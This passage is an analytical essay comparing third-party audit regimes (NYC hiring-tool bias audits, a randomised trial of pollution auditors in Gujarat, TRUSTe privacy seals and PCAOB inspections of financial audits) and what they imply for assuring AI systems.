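Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure.

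For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The same software is covered at a company that relies on its score alone, but may not be at one where recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

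Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a low published ratio could help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more.

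Selective posting can mislead readers even if every audit is accurate. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit of one tool, and 60 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 5 of those 60 employers and 30 of the other 40 post their results, readers will see 35 audits. About 86% of the posted audits will report a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 40% of all 100 audits.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of the audits. The researchers collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 25 ratios, each with an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, it would have a 53% chance of containing at least one ratio below 0.8.

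In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 people who had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Some auditors used invented test data, sometimes generating the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so an audit based on them would clear almost any tool.

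The city did little to catch such problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

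The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The responsible department now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigates.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think it is impossible to tell from public information, because outsiders don't know which employers use the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using them for jobs in the city, but its human recruiters may be more or less biased than the tools were.

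### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Much stronger evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly selected half for a package of four changes:

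- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Rechecks.** An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the rechecks.

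Near the end of the trial, the agencies also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

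The trial also measured whether the new system reduced harm. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The average effect was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

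The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Audits in Gujarat had a lot of room to improve, since regulators, auditors and plants all agreed beforehand that the old ones were unreliable. The same changes would achieve less where auditors are already mostly honest.

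### Trust seals on websites

A voluntary scheme may also attract the organisations with the most to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal to show that they respected users' privacy. He checked its members against data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically for spam, spyware and scams. (Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

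A seal is evidence that a website is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than a well-known honest site does, and TRUSTe did little to keep dishonest sites out. It charged fees to the sites it certified, relied heavily on their own statements, and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

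TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, since a bad site might improve enough to qualify and still be worse than a typical site that never applied. Edelman's comparison shows that users who took the seal as a sign of safety were mistaken, but it doesn't show that certification made any site worse.

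TRUSTe's criteria also didn't cover everything that users cared about. A site could meet them even if its privacy policy let it share email addresses. A test address given to one such certified site received 485 emails a week. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some value as a sign of safety.

A poor seal can last for years. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and that users who learned slowly kept trusting the seal after worse sites joined. Early results from a voluntary AI scheme could be misleading for the same reason.

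### Inspections of financial audits

Company accounts have the most mature system of outside assurance, and regulators still find many poor audits. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection each year. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports the share with significant deficiencies:

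| Auditors | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | – | – | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | – | – | 33% |

The PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

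A deficiency is usually a fault in the auditor's work, and the accounts are not necessarily misstated (PCAOB, 2026), so these figures don't mean that a third of company accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, points out that inspectors also concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, so the rates may not represent a firm's audits as a whole.

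It is also unclear why the largest firms' results improved so much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that the improvement from 2024 to 2025 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Auditors may have done better work, or inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. A fall in recorded faults is good evidence of better audits only if inspections stay the same, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the better results coincided with a mostly new board and inspection programme. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, internationally, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, after years of gradual decline.

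### The conditions that mattered

| | Who chose and paid | Rechecks | Access | Who saw the result | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York hiring tools** | Employer | Few and superficial | Often not to the vendor's model or training data | Public, if the employer posted it | No minimum ratio; possible lawsuits |
| **Gujarat, old system** | Plant | Very few | Visits to the plant | Regulator | Severe on paper, but the regulator distrusted the reports |
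| **Gujarat, new system** | Random assignment, central pool | 20% of readings | Visits to the plant | Regulator | Penalties, harshest for the worst polluters; accuracy affected auditors' pay |
| **TRUSTe** | Website | Mainly complaints | Mainly the site's own statements | Public saw the seal | Hardly any revocations |
| **US company accounts** | Company | Regulator inspects a selection | Confidential records | Public | Regulator can fine auditors and decide who may audit |

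Auditors in Gujarat could visit the plants under both systems, so access alone did not produce honest reports. The old system also had several safeguards that people often propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Even so, nearly three in ten of the readings that the agencies rechecked had been falsely reported as compliant. Accreditation and rotation may be worthwhile, but neither removes an auditor's reason to please the client who pays.

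Publication can help, but in New York it gave employers a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could expose them to lawsuits while a missing report was unlikely to be noticed. In Gujarat, reports went to the regulator, and plants reduced pollution without any publicity. The bank could likewise agree before the work begins that APRA will receive the firm's report whatever its conclusion. The board could then publish a summary, but it couldn't hide a bad result from APRA.

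Accurate reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could penalise a plant, and the bank, under its own claim, must return to sorting by hand after a breach.

### Unearned credibility

Critics of assurance worry that it can make a bad system look trustworthy, which some call "audit washing". TRUSTe is the clearest example, but Gerchick and colleagues found similar claims in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Assurance could then be worse than none, for example if the bank's board saw a clean statement and cancelled the weekly sample, replacing a good check with a weak assessment.

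Brundage and colleagues reply that better institutions can prevent this. They want AI auditors to have deep access to confidential information and to disclose their financial relationships. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

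The Gujarat trial supports their reply on the central point, because changing auditors' incentives made reports more truthful and reduced pollution. But the regulator there could require plants to take part, whereas a company that volunteers for an assessment can refuse an assigned auditor or drop out when the questions become difficult. The record of reform is also poor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any sector, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the PCAOB but let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. It also rejected mandatory rotation, which three former heads of the securities regulator had supported.

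The critics are therefore right about voluntary seals that applicants pay for and nobody rechecks, but assurance doesn't have to work that way, as Brundage and colleagues argue. A supervisor that wants better assurance probably has to impose it. APRA's cyber security assessments only partly did this, because each firm still appointed its own auditor.

### How far the results carry over to AI

A conflict of interest works in much the same way whether the auditor measures smoke or missed messages. The audits differ more in how they measure. Gujarat's auditors compared a physical reading with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the reading at the same place. Many AI audits have no agreed limit, as the EU's audits of online platforms showed. Auditing the bank's sorter is more like auditing a factory chimney, because the bank has written down its limit and its definition of hardship.

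Rechecking rare errors is harder, though. Suppose a second firm rechecks 4,000 of the 20,000 live messages that the outside firm sampled. About 40 of those 4,000 show hardship. If the sorter actually misses 3 in 1,000 hardship messages, three times the limit, the second firm has only an 11% chance of finding a miss. It would learn more by checking the labels. If the outside firm's readers had overlooked half of the hardship messages, they would have recorded about 20 where the second firm found 40. Any rerun would also have to use the same version of the model.

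Random assignment needs enough competent assessors. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors in New York, and three of them, including Brown's firm BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

A supervisor could run a trial like Gujarat's on AI systems. If assessors chosen by firms wrongly approved 29% of systems and assigned assessors wrongly approved 6%, a trial with 50 systems in each group would have a more than 80% chance of detecting the difference. APRA's cyber security programme was due to cover more than 300 firms, so a trial of that size is realistic.

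The same trial could measure harm. Suppose all 100 systems were sorters like the bank's, and each firm read a weekly sample containing about 100 hardship messages. Over six months, the firms in each group would check 130,000 hardship messages. If the usual miss rate was 1 in 1,000 and better assurance halved it, readers would find about 130 misses in one group and 65 in the other. Unless the systems differed greatly, chance would be very unlikely to explain that gap. At the bank's labour costs, reading the samples would cost about $8.6 million.
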